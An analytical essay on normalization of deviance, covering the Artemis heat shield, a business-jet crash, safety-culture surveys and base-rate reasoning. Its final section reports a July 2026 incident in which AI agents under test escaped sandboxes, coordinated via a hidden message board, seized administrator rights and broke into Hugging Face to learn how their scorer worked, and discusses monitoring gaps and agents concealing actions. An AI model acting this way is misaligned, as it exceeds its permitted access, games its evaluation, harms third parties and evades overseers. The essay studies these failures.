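Artemis I, an uncrewed test of NASA's Orion capsule, flew around the Moon and returned to Earth on December 11, 2022. Orion's heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. Engineers expected it to wear down gradually. Instead, charred pieces broke off in more than 100 places. Astronauts aboard would have been unharmed, but *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), a report by NASA's Office of Inspector General, treated the damage as a significant risk to the next crew.

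Investigators traced the damage to gas that Avcoat gives off when heated, which builds up pressure unless the material is permeable enough to let it escape. Artemis I had used a "skip entry", in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then makes its final descent. NASA concluded that this path had contributed heavily to the pressure. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that the more permeable parts of the shield had not lost char in the same way, which supported the explanation.

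The heat shield for Artemis II was already on its capsule. NASA decided to keep the shield, remove the skip from the return path, and send four astronauts.

*Normalization of deviance*, an article published in The Space Review before the flight, made the diagnosis by name. It said NASA had chosen "to accept deviation from the desired standard" by avoiding the worst conditions when it should have fixed the shield. It compared this to airline pilots who habitually touch down too far along the runway, almost always without harm. The article made both a shift claim and a warrant claim, but it predicted only that the shield would crack, probably without catastrophic results.

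Camarda, who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, was much more alarmed. He explained why in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), written after he attended a review at NASA headquarters on January 8. Part of his argument was that Apollo's engineers had expected solid blocks of Avcoat to crack, so they packed the material into a honeycomb whose walls would stop cracks from spreading. Orion used a honeycomb on a successful test flight in 2014, and NASA then changed to blocks despite a formal dissent by some of its engineers.

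Camarda's main technical objection was to the tool NASA used to estimate cracking. Its makers had calibrated it on flat samples 4 to 6 inches across, and it indicated where a crack might start. He thought it could not predict when large pieces would break away from a curved shield 16.5 feet wide, so nobody had grounds to call its results "conservative". He saw the same mistake in Thiokol's erosion model, which ignored how the booster joint opened under pressure.

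He also doubted that a new return path would help. According to a chart he had seen in a NASA report, about 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first period of heating, before the long pause that NASA blamed. The new shield was also less permeable than the old one, which should have made it more likely to shed material. Camarda told reporters that flying it was like "playing Russian roulette", according to Fortune (2026).

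At the January meeting he pointed out that Avcoat had cracked and shed pieces in a laboratory test in 2019. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, answered that "hindsight is 20/20", according to Camarda. That was a fair defence of the engineers who had overlooked the result in 2019, but it didn't justify launching, because NASA had yet to make that decision and could take the result into account.

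### NASA's answer

Berger (2026) reported in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* that NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said he had "full confidence" in the shield after briefings and a half-day review with outside experts. Isaacman had announced at the start of the review that he accepted the plan to fly, so the meeting did more to test the critics' confidence than NASA's. Kshatriya cited the Artemis I flight data, ground tests and engineering models. NASA also presented a torch test of the structure beneath the shield as evidence that it would give some protection if the shield failed. Camarda took this as a sign of desperation.

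Other sceptics were less certain than he was. Scientific American reports that Olivas, the other outside expert at the meeting, disagreed with him. It also quotes a critic named Pope, who thought the mission would probably succeed but put the risk of heat-shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. Pope objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew.

Camarda also describes a member of NASA's independent review team who said early on that he would not fly on Artemis II, but later changed his mind. Camarda blames a large amount of one-sided information, but months of evidence could also have given the reviewer good reason to change his mind. Outsiders could not tell which had happened because NASA blacked out almost all of the team's final report. The public had to rely mostly on NASA's assurance, though the secrecy did not make the decision wrong.

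Orion splashed down on April 10, 2026, with all four astronauts safe. In October, NASA (2026) published a fuller analysis of the heat shield and concluded that it had performed as expected. Inspectors had found nine spots of char loss on the main dish, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). Laboratory work on the shield was still under way at that point.

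### Does a safe return refute the diagnosis?

The safe return is very weak evidence against the accident claim. Pope's highest estimate of the risk, 1 in 5, implies an 80 percent chance that the crew would come home. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 implies a 99.9 percent chance. If those two estimates seemed equally plausible before the flight, the safe return raises the probability of the lower one from 50 percent to only about 56 percent (0.999 ÷ 1.799). It is even weaker evidence for choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50.

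The condition of the shield is much better evidence, because NASA and Camarda expected different results. The day before splashdown, National Geographic reported that NASA expected some char loss, but less than on Artemis I. Camarda had written that the new path would do little to prevent char loss. NASA found nine damaged spots, whereas Camarda's figures would imply roughly 41 to 46 (40 to 45 percent of 103) if the new path had removed only the losses that came after the first period of heating.

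That comparison is rough. Camarda's percentages referred to medium and large pieces, while NASA counted spots of any size, and the steeper new path also changed the early heating. But these differences are unlikely to explain so wide a gap, especially since the new shield was less permeable and, by Camarda's reasoning, should have done worse. NASA, not Camarda, was right about the effect of the return path.

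NASA used its explanation of the damage to make a prediction that could have been wrong but turned out to be right. That is a reason to think NASA had better evidence before the flight than Camarda allowed.

Part of the warrant claim remains unresolved. An uncrewed flight could have produced the same evidence about the shield without risking anyone. It is also easier to predict less damage on average than to rule out one very large piece breaking off in the wrong place, and the nine spots don't show that NASA's tool could rule that out. Whether the added risk was worth avoiding another expensive and time-consuming test depends on how large the risk looked beforehand and how much a delay would have cost. A critic who thought in January that the crew shouldn't fly can still reasonably think so.

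The flight does not affect the claim that a shift occurred. In 2022 NASA expected the char to wear away without breaking off in pieces, and in 2026 it launched a crew expecting some pieces to come off. That is a shift by the definition used here, and NASA made it openly.

However, NASA responded to the first damage very differently from how it had responded to the shuttle's foam problem. It waited more than three years before flying the capsule again, looked for the cause, and changed the conditions of the flight. It has also changed the heat shield for Artemis III to make the blocks more uniform and their permeability more consistent. *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*, published soon after splashdown, described the mission as the last for this version of the shield. So far, NASA has treated the damage as a fault to correct rather than a precedent, which is the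 strongest argument against calling the case normalization of deviance.

The next inspection will show whether that lasts. Nine damaged spots is far fewer than the 103 on Artemis I, but the original expectation was that none of the char would break away. If the next shield to return from the Moon has twenty damaged spots, it should be compared with that expectation rather than with Artemis I.

### Why the warnings we know about mostly came true

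Disasters make earlier warnings both famous and available. Boisjoly's memo circulated to very few people until he read it aloud to the Presidential Commission on February 25, 1986. BP released the Texas City survey after the explosion, and the Coast Guard published Lochridge's inspection as an exhibit in September 2024. If Challenger had returned safely, the memo would probably still be in a company file, along with whatever other engineers wrote about parts that never failed. Inquiries collect the papers of organisations that have had a catastrophe, but nobody collects those of organisations that haven't.

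Internal BP documents from 2002 to 2005 showed that BP knew of significant safety problems at its Texas City refinery and at 34 other business units, according to preliminary findings summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues*. If each unit's documents count as one warning, one warning in 35 preceded the Texas City explosion. The figure is crude, because some of the other units may have had milder problems, fixed them in time, or had accidents of their own. But someone who read only the Texas City documents would think such warnings far more predictive than someone who read all 35 sets would.

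Artemis II does not correct this bias. Like Challenger, it was not chosen at random. It is on the list because its critics were unusually public and its crew survived. It would be meaningless to add it to the four disasters and conclude that warnings come true 80 percent of the time.

These documents show that people can recognize an unwarranted risk without hindsight. Boisjoly's case alone is enough to show this, since he named the part, the mechanism and the mistaken decision six months before the disaster. But a manager who receives such a memo can't judge from these documents how likely its author is to be right, because that depends on how many similar warnings lead to nothing. The same information is missing for the warnings about AI agents that people recalled after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

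## Can the signs be measured, and how often does nothing follow?

To find out how many warnings lead to nothing, researchers have to look for the same signs in organisations that have had no accident. Business aviation is a good place to start because many airplanes record what their pilots do whether or not anything goes wrong.

On the night of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. Its gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the airplane is parked, was on because the pilots had not released it when they started the engines. They had also skipped the flight-control check, in which a pilot moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder through their full range. The check would have revealed the problem before the airplane left the ramp.

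A recorder on board held data from the airplane's last 176 takeoffs, all flown by the same two pilots over nine months. The NTSB found two complete checks and 16 partial ones. The pilots had skipped the complete check before 173 of the 175 takeoffs before the crash, which the agency gives as 98 percent. A list in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) shows that they checked the controls less often as time went on. They made at least a partial check before eight of the first 14 takeoffs, but only ten of the other 162.

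They may once have followed the procedure. A contract pilot who had flown a few times with one of the two several years earlier told investigators that this colleague made a complete check before each of those flights. But people may be more careful in front of a newcomer.

Bloggers soon called the crash a case of normalization of deviance, and Schneier did the same in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*. The crash fits the popular meaning of the term better than Vaughan's, because nobody at the company had formally reviewed the missing checks and accepted them. The shift claim is still easy to establish, because the manufacturer's checklist required the check and the recorder showed that the pilots had almost stopped doing it.

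Anyone who read the recorder's memory card could have found this out months before the crash. But the company had no program for monitoring flight data, and the chief pilot, who was responsible for ensuring that pilots followed procedures, was one of the two pilots who skipped them. Outside auditors had passed the company in 2010 and 2012. The 2012 auditors did not watch a flight, because none was scheduled during their visit.

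The pilots had little reason to notice a problem. On each of the 175 earlier takeoffs, the elevators began to move normally as the airplane gained speed, so the gust lock must have been off. The missing check made no difference on any of those flights, because a check matters only when someone has made the mistake it is meant to catch.

### The same check on other airplanes

The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), an industry group, to find out how common the omission was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 airplanes from 2013 to 2015. Pilots failed to make a complete check before 25,381 of those flights, or 17.66 percent. In most of these cases they made a partial check, but before 2,923 flights, or 2.03 percent of the total, they made no valid check.

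These figures probably make the industry look better than it is. They come from the roughly 1 percent of business operators that monitored their flight data, and an operator that pays to monitor its pilots is likely to be more careful than one that doesn't.

Even so, this measurement of non-compliance did not begin with a list of accidents, and NBAA attributes no crash to any of the 25,381 incomplete checks. An auditor who had predicted an accident after each one would have been wrong almost every time. But the omission isn't necessarily safe. Even if all 25,381 takeoffs were uneventful, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the crash risk would be about 1 in 8,500 per takeoff. An operator that flew 500 times a year at that risk could expect a crash about every 17 years.

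The Bedford pilots made no check at all before 158 of 176 takeoffs, or 90 percent, compared with 2 percent across the monitored fleet. The NTSB had suggested that they "may not have been an outlier", since two people who always fly together can both drift from procedure with nobody to correct them, but on this measure they were. Someone with both sets of figures could have picked out this crew without knowing about the crash.

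However, NBAA published its rates by month, not by crew. If all 379 airplanes flew equally often, a rate of 2.03 percent could mean that about eight of them never had a check, or that every crew forgot it once in 50 takeoffs. Only the first would suggest that some crews had come to regard skipping the check as normal. An operator that wants to detect normalization needs to see how the omissions are distributed among its crews, because an average can hide a few crews like the one at Bedford.

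The crash changed behavior only a little. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80 percent before the accident to 1.47 percent after the NTSB's preliminary report, but returned to about 2 percent by the end of 2015. Some of the fall may have been unrelated to the Bedford crash, since the earlier average includes January 2013, when the share was unusually high at 6.29 percent. The overall rate of incomplete checks was 17.66 percent up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58 percent in the three months after it.

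Broader measures of rule-breaking are even less useful for picking out danger. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, 49 percent of which involved at least one deliberate departure from procedure. It also cites data showing that crews carried on with 97 percent of unstable landing approaches, although most airlines tell them to abandon these. Deliberate non-compliance does make further errors more likely, according to the same industry data, but it happens on too many flights for an airline to use it to pick out the dangerous ones.

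### Asking people how safe their work is

Most workplaces don't have a recorder that shows whether people followed a procedure, so many companies instead survey workers about "safety culture" or "safety climate", roughly how seriously people there take safety. The score is meant to be a leading indicator, a measurement taken before any accident that shows whether the risk of one is rising.

In November 2004, Statoil lost control of a well on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil platform it operated. Gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite. Most of the crew left by helicopter, while about 35 people stayed behind to stop the blowout (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). They broke several safety regulations to restore the main power and pump drilling mud into the well. A count of violations that night would therefore have included the actions that saved the platform.

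Workers on Snorre Alpha filled in a safety-culture survey the year before the blowout there. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey's results with two investigations of the blowout. According to *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), the survey had given no warning and had even pointed to the opposite outcome.

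Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had a chance to repeat the test. In 2013 they surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron, and 31 of its 76 members replied. For each of 28 subjects, the respondents read five descriptions of working life and chose the one closest to their own, rather than rating statements from one to five. The descriptions ranged from a "pathological" culture to a "generative" one, the most mature. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing.

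On most subjects, the survey gave a better impression of the squadron than the accident investigation did. For example, 73 percent of respondents chose the most mature description of how crew members watch each other for stress and fatigue, but investigators found that the accident crew were irritated and distracted while taxiing and did not discuss it. The copilot noticed the light post and decided not to mention it.

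The study's title overstates the result, though, because one squadron can't establish that good scores predict accidents. A high score would be a useful warning only if squadrons with high scores crashed more often than those with low ones, and nobody has shown that they do. The investigators also knew that the rotor had hit a post, so hindsight may have made their account harsher. They examined one crew on one afternoon, while the survey covered the habits of a whole squadron.

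The survey's scores were generally good, but it did find one real weakness. When respondents were asked what happens after someone writes a safety report, the most common answer, chosen by 39 percent, was that nothing changes. A commander who had looked at that answer instead of the overall scores would have had something specific to follow up. Investigators later noted that the squadron had had a similar accident three years before.

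Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, took the viewpoint of a manager deciding whether to act on survey results. They looked back at three major close calls on Norwegian offshore installations. Only one of the installations had scored below the industry average a year earlier. The scores changed so little over time that they might not have led a manager to act. Kvalheim and colleagues called the results inconclusive.

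These studies all began with a serious incident and worked backward. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) used a better design, because it compared installations that had many leaks with installations that had few. It drew on a survey of 2,188 people at one oil and gas company, covering 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks of oil or gas over the next 12 months, and the scores accounted for more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

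But installations with worse scores had also had more leaks in the 12 months before the survey. Workers who have just dealt with several leaks may well give their employer a poor score, and whatever caused those leaks may cause more the following year. A manager could perhaps have made the same forecast by counting last year's leaks. To find out whether the survey improves on that count, researchers would need to compare installations with the same number of earlier leaks but different scores.

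Røed, Vinnem and Nistov explain in *Artikkel om årsakene til hydrokarbonlekkasjer på norsk sokkel* that the Norwegian industry counts leaks as precursors to disasters because a major accident can begin with a leak. Leaks happen often enough for researchers to compare one installation with another, which is impossible with something as rare as a blowout. But the result applies to disasters only if the same conditions cause both.

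The leak study and the close calls are compatible, because scores can correlate with leaks on average across 28 installations without identifying the one where the next major incident will happen. Steijn (2024) concludes that research has not yet settled whether safety culture and safety performance are related at all. For now, a poor score is a reason to ask more questions, though a good one is weak evidence of safety.

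### Monitoring assumptions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes measuring whether the assumptions behind safety measures hold, which is more specific than measuring attitudes. Every safety measure depends on assumptions about equipment, people and management, and accidents often happen because one of them was wrong from the start or stopped being true. *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015) defines a leading indicator as a sign that an assumption has failed or is getting weaker.

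An organisation using the method first identifies the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. It then lists the controls meant to prevent those conditions and the assumptions each control depends on. For each important assumption, it decides how to keep it true, how to limit the damage if it fails, and when to check it. Someone must also be responsible for acting on the result.

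Applied to the Gulfstream, the method might have produced a list like this.

| Assumption | How someone could have checked it | What investigators found after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots check the controls before takeoff | Read the airplane's recorder | Two complete checks in 176 takeoffs |
| With the gust lock on, the throttle levers cannot move more than 6 degrees | Push the levers on a parked airplane | On nine other G-IVs, they moved 18 to 24 degrees |
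| Pilots will abandon a takeoff if the controls are locked | Try it in a simulator without warning the crew | The pilots waited about ten seconds after recognizing the problem before they braked |
| Outside audits will catch pilots who skip procedures | Ask whether the auditors watched a flight | The 2012 auditors did not |

Gulfstream had fitted the G-IV with a mechanical interlock to stop pilots from applying takeoff power with the gust lock on. It didn't work as intended, and the Federal Aviation Administration failed to notice this when it certified the airplane. NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* lists both failures as contributing causes. There is no sign that anyone gradually relaxed this standard, so an auditor looking for normalization would have had nothing to find. A mechanic could have found the fault years before the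 crash by measuring the angle of the throttle levers on a parked airplane.

The assumptions also depended on each other. The control check was meant to reveal that a crew had forgotten to release the gust lock, and the interlock was meant to protect them if they still hadn't noticed. Pilots who skipped the check were relying, probably without thinking about it, on an interlock that could not work as intended. Someone who looked at either problem alone might have judged it tolerable because the other safeguard was there.

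Leveson's method does not require knowing the true safety boundary in advance. It turns a vague worry about drift into questions with definite answers. It can also support a warrant claim, because an organisation that cites one control to justify relaxing another should be able to show that the cited control works.

The table is easy to write now because we know which assumptions failed. Before the crash, a full list for a business jet would have had hundreds or thousands of entries, and this jet's operator had three employees. The manufacturer could have tested the interlock for the whole fleet, but only the operator could have checked its own pilots' habits. People can also leave out an assumption because it seems too obvious to write down.

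An organisation can also get used to a failed assumption, as NASA did with violations of its ban on shuttle debris, so people need to decide beforehand how they will respond to a bad result. Even then, a failed assumption shows that a safeguard is missing, but it doesn't show how likely an accident is.

### What the research leaves out

Research on normalization of deviance offers little new data for estimating that likelihood. Sedlar and colleagues found 147 papers in four databases and kept the 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries. By their count, 21 of the 33 relied on secondary material rather than new data, and seven of the others were case studies.

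Many of the studies began with cases where harm had already occurred. For instance, three of the healthcare papers analysed 34, 25 and 19 legal or insurance claims. Researchers can use such files to count how often clinicians departed from good practice before a patient was injured, but not how often they did the same thing when the patient was fine. A few researchers observed or interviewed people at work, including train and tram drivers. But in their table of the evidence behind each paper, the reviewers describe none of the papers as comparing organisations that had accidents with similar ones that had not.

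Sedlar and colleagues combined the papers' themes into a model of how normalization develops, in which production pressure and other features of the organisation encourage people to depart from procedure. They describe the model as preliminary and untested, and a single researcher did the coding behind it.

The missing comparison is a particular problem here because the theory treats a lack of bad consequences as one of the causes of normalization. An organisation's record can therefore appear to support the theory whether or not it has an accident, since a clean record can be read as good luck that feeds the process. To test the theory, researchers would have to identify normalization by some sign other than accidents or their absence, then follow organisations with and without it for the same length of time.

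The review does mention one possible sign. Dillon, Rogers and two colleagues counted the anomalies that NASA staff reported on shuttle missions and found that the number fell over time before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters, a trend anyone could have plotted beforehand. They thought staff had stopped reporting familiar problems, not that engineers had solved them.

A falling count of reports is ambiguous on its own, though, because the count would also fall if engineers were fixing the shuttle. An auditor could distinguish the two explanations by inspecting the hardware independently. If the damage stays the same while the reports decline, people have probably changed what they consider worth reporting.

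### How often a sound diagnosis is followed by nothing

Suppose that 10,000 organisations do hazardous work and that 100 of them will have a disaster in the next ten years. Suppose also that a careful auditor would find signs of normalization in 90 percent of those 100 and in 20 percent of the other 9,900. These numbers are invented, and the 90 percent is generous to the auditor.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total | Chance of disaster |
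|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 90 | 1,980 | 2,070 | 4.3% |
| Signs absent | 10 | 7,920 | 7,930 | 0.13% |
| All organisations | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

When the auditor finds the signs, a disaster follows in 90 cases out of 2,070, or 4.3 percent, so almost 96 percent of predictions based on the signs alone would be wrong. This happens even with a good test, because there are 99 times as many safe organisations as doomed ones, and the auditor finds the signs in a fifth of the safe ones, or 1,980 organisations.

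A manager needs to know how often disaster follows the signs. Disaster inquiries don't show this, because they cover only organisations that had a disaster. The signs were present in 90 of the 100 organisations in the first column, but that doesn't mean the signs lead to disaster 90 percent of the time.

The answer depends heavily on how common the signs are in organisations that stay safe. The next table changes only that figure.

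| Safe organisations with the signs | Organisations flagged | Chance of disaster if flagged | Chance if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 2,070 | 4.3% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 5,040 | 1.8% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the signs are worthless even though they appear before 90 percent of disasters. None of the 33 papers in the review is designed to show which row is closest to the truth. NBAA's 17.66 percent is the closest to a measured figure, but it is a percentage of takeoffs rather than operators and covers only one procedure.

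The table also shows why a precise sign is better than a broad one. "People here sometimes break rules" is true of nearly every organisation, so it sits near the bottom row. "This crew made no control check on nine takeoffs out of ten" is true of very few, so it would be closer to the top.

### When a probable false alarm is worth acting on

A 4.3 percent chance of disaster can be a good reason to act. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion and a $5 million repair would halve the chance of one. The repair would save an organisation with the signs $21.7 million on average (half of 4.35 percent of $1 billion). It would save an organisation without them about $630,000, so it is worth paying for only when the signs are present.

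If all 2,070 flagged organisations made the repair, they would spend $10.35 billion and prevent about 45 disasters that would have cost $45 billion. The auditor's advice would therefore be right, even though nearly all of the organisations would have been safe without the repair.

By the same arithmetic, a critic could not justify a $100 million shutdown from the signs alone, even if it were the only remedy, because the expected saving is $21.7 million. Roger Boisjoly's request for a team to fix the shuttle's booster joint was much easier to justify on an uncertain warning than grounding the fleet would have been.

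An organisation can also pay for better information before it decides on anything expensive. Suppose a second test picks up 80 percent of the flagged organisations that are heading for disaster and only 10 percent of the rest. It would leave 270 organisations flagged, of which 72 would have a disaster, so the chance of disaster would rise from 4.3 to about 27 percent. The shutdown would then be worth considering. However, the second test would also clear 18 organisations that were heading for disaster.

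This works only if the second test does not repeat the mistakes of the first. A second reviewer who reads the same file or knows the first one's conclusion adds much less than inspecting the hardware or testing the part in question. On the Gulfstream, the recorder data could have revealed the crew's habit, and a quick test of the interlock would then have shown that the habit mattered more than anyone thought.

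Critics who make such diagnoses will usually look wrong, because we should expect a safe outcome, like that of Artemis II, in most cases whether or not the critic had a point. Counting how many of their warnings came true is therefore a poor way to judge them. It is fairer to compare the organisations they flagged with the ones they cleared. The auditor in this example is wrong about 1,980 organisations, yet the flagged organisations are about 34 times as likely to have a disaster as the ones that pass.

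## Were the warnings before the July 2026 Hugging Face incident recognisable at the time?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since published a dated account of the earlier warning signs, including which ones its staff saw and some of their decisions. Outsiders can therefore compare each sign with the standard it broke, which is rarely possible so soon after an accident.

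### What happened

The models were working as agents, each using a computer to carry out a long task on its own. The tasks came from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), intending to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

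According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, the company's agents reached the internet on July 8 and got into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. They took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on July 20 the staff found evidence linking the agents to the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) emphasises that OpenAI went about a week without knowing what its models had done.

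Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the agents' behavior with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also came out on August 26. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

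Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. They soon found other ways to produce the answers, but they assumed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

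### What the public could have known

Seven months before the incident, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published an essay applying Vaughan's term to AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended the essay to readers worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Willison had wondered whether anyone would care about this weakness before it caused serious economic harm. Rehberger's use of the term suggested that people might not, as long as they kept getting away with it.

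The essay warned about an industry's habits and didn't predict this incident. No outsider planted instructions for OpenAI's agents, but there is a resemblance, because agents read messages from strangers on the board and adopted the goals they found there. Anyone who had worried about models obeying untrusted text had identified one of the weaknesses involved, though probably without imagining that other models would write the text.

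In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a more specific list. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. They proposed seven indicators that people might be losing control of an AI system:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behavior
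- unauthorized acquisition of resources
- pursuit of goals that the designers did not intend
- gradual drift in behavior

Their definition of manipulation includes coordination between AI systems that gets around human control. An OpenAI employee who saw agents leaving each other notes and using the internet without permission could have matched both to this list in May.

The framework's warning scale was less useful. It was a poor leading indicator because it may have given the same level before and after the attack. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and Level 2 applies when several research findings point to the same indicator or when isolated incidents occur in real use. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, research and real use. That seems to put the level at 2 or higher, although they declined to name one. On August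 6, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assessed the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents and again arrived at Level 2, although the full extent of the attack was not yet public.

The scale is also hard to use. Level 3 can apply when two indicators occur in the same system, and the institute found two in the Hugging Face case alone. If the institute's analysts can reasonably assign different levels after the event, a company could easily have chosen the less alarming one beforehand.

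The best public evidence about how models behave came from METR. Its Frontier Risk Report covered February and March 2026, and the progress report METR (2026) dates it May 19, seven weeks before the main activity began. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the catalogue METR compiled for that report, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR still adds to the catalogue, so the count in May may have been lower. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to hide what it was doing.

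METR also found, reassuringly, that no agent in its catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied". But OpenAI acknowledges that it had mostly monitored models' written reasoning when staff used them for coding, rather than during research runs like these. A reader of the catalogue in June would have known that agents sometimes broke out of their limits, but could not have known that OpenAI was running its most persistent models without this kind of monitoring.

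OpenAI's engineers knew about the general hazard too. On July 1, one of them, Abhishek Bhardwaj, explained at a conference how OpenAI built strong sandboxes. He said models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" by seizing control of the system they run on, The Stack reported. By then, agents had been misusing a service outside the sandboxes for weeks.

These warnings show that this type of accident was foreseeable, but not that OpenAI had relaxed a standard. That depends on what its staff saw and how they responded.

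### What OpenAI's staff saw

The original standard was isolation. In many training and test runs, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. From mid-May onward, agents broke one or both of these limits through a shared internal service that supplied them with software.

| Sign | Who noticed at the time | Standard it broke | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13: agents begin leaving notes for one another | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Agents on separate tasks work alone | None |
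| May and June: agents in training probe their surroundings more often and share more serious information | Nobody, until a review after the incident | Agents keep to the tools and contacts they are given | None |
| Late May: an agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet | An internal team | Agents work alone and offline | Not disclosed |
| June 26: agents gain administrator rights over the shared service | Nobody, until July 5 | Agents have only limited access | None |
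| June 27: a security tool detects suspicious network activity | On-call responders | Agents stay inside their own environment | Let the test continue |
| July 4–5: the shared service fails, and staff find the administrator-level break-in | Security responders and their leaders | Agents have only limited access | Rebuild the service, close the known route and resume testing on July 7 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several signs. These are different failures, because people can normalize only what they have noticed. The case for normalization therefore rests on the three signs that somebody saw. The signs that nobody saw are evidence of poor monitoring.

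### Seen and accepted

The decision of June 27, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, is the closest match to Vaughan's definition. OpenAI expected its agents to stay isolated. According to its report, responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. They then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

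The reason may have been innocent. Someone who investigates an alert about a hacking test expects to find hacking, just as NASA expected to replace some of the shuttle's tiles after every flight. On-call staff may have thought the agents were doing roughly what the test required. But each agent's task in ExploitGym was to attack one piece of software through one particular flaw, which did not require agents on separate tasks to share a message board.

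Even leaving aside what later happened to Hugging Face, it is hard to see how the evidence justified letting the run continue. The responders apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator rights the day before, so a fair judgment has to leave that out too. But they did know that agents with strong hacking skills had found an unapproved way to communicate and move around. Stopping the run while someone found out how would have delayed a test, and OpenAI accepted that kind of delay a week later when it paused a number of evaluations.

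Stopping the run might not have prevented the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started work in July, and they found new ways to communicate and reach the internet after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. OpenAI had also trained the main model during the weeks when the earlier message board existed, and stopping one run in June would have left that model unchanged. A proper investigation might have led OpenAI to examine the training.

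One decision by on-call staff is also weak evidence of a gradual process. In the booster case, NASA's first acceptance of damage became a precedent for accepting more damage later. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI cited the June 27 decision afterward, and responders took the next break-in much more seriously.

### Seen and repaired

On July 5, staff found the break-in, took the shared service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service and told its developer about the flaw. They did not accept the deviation, so their response doesn't meet the definition of normalization.

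But the responders repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behavior. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Rebuilding the service wiped the board, and testing resumed. The earliest agents that Wijk and colleagues studied began work at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached an outside website about three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8. NASA made a similar mistake in 1983, when it closed its record of the lost foam because workers had repaired the tiles.

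According to The Decoder, TIME quoted an anonymous employee who described this as the usual pattern: "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." If that is accurate, OpenAI's staff may have come to treat escapes as routine faults, fixing each one without asking why models kept escaping, which would be normalization in Vaughan's sense. However, this is one person's description, given after the incident, and a company that fixes every escape it finds has not obviously lowered its standard.

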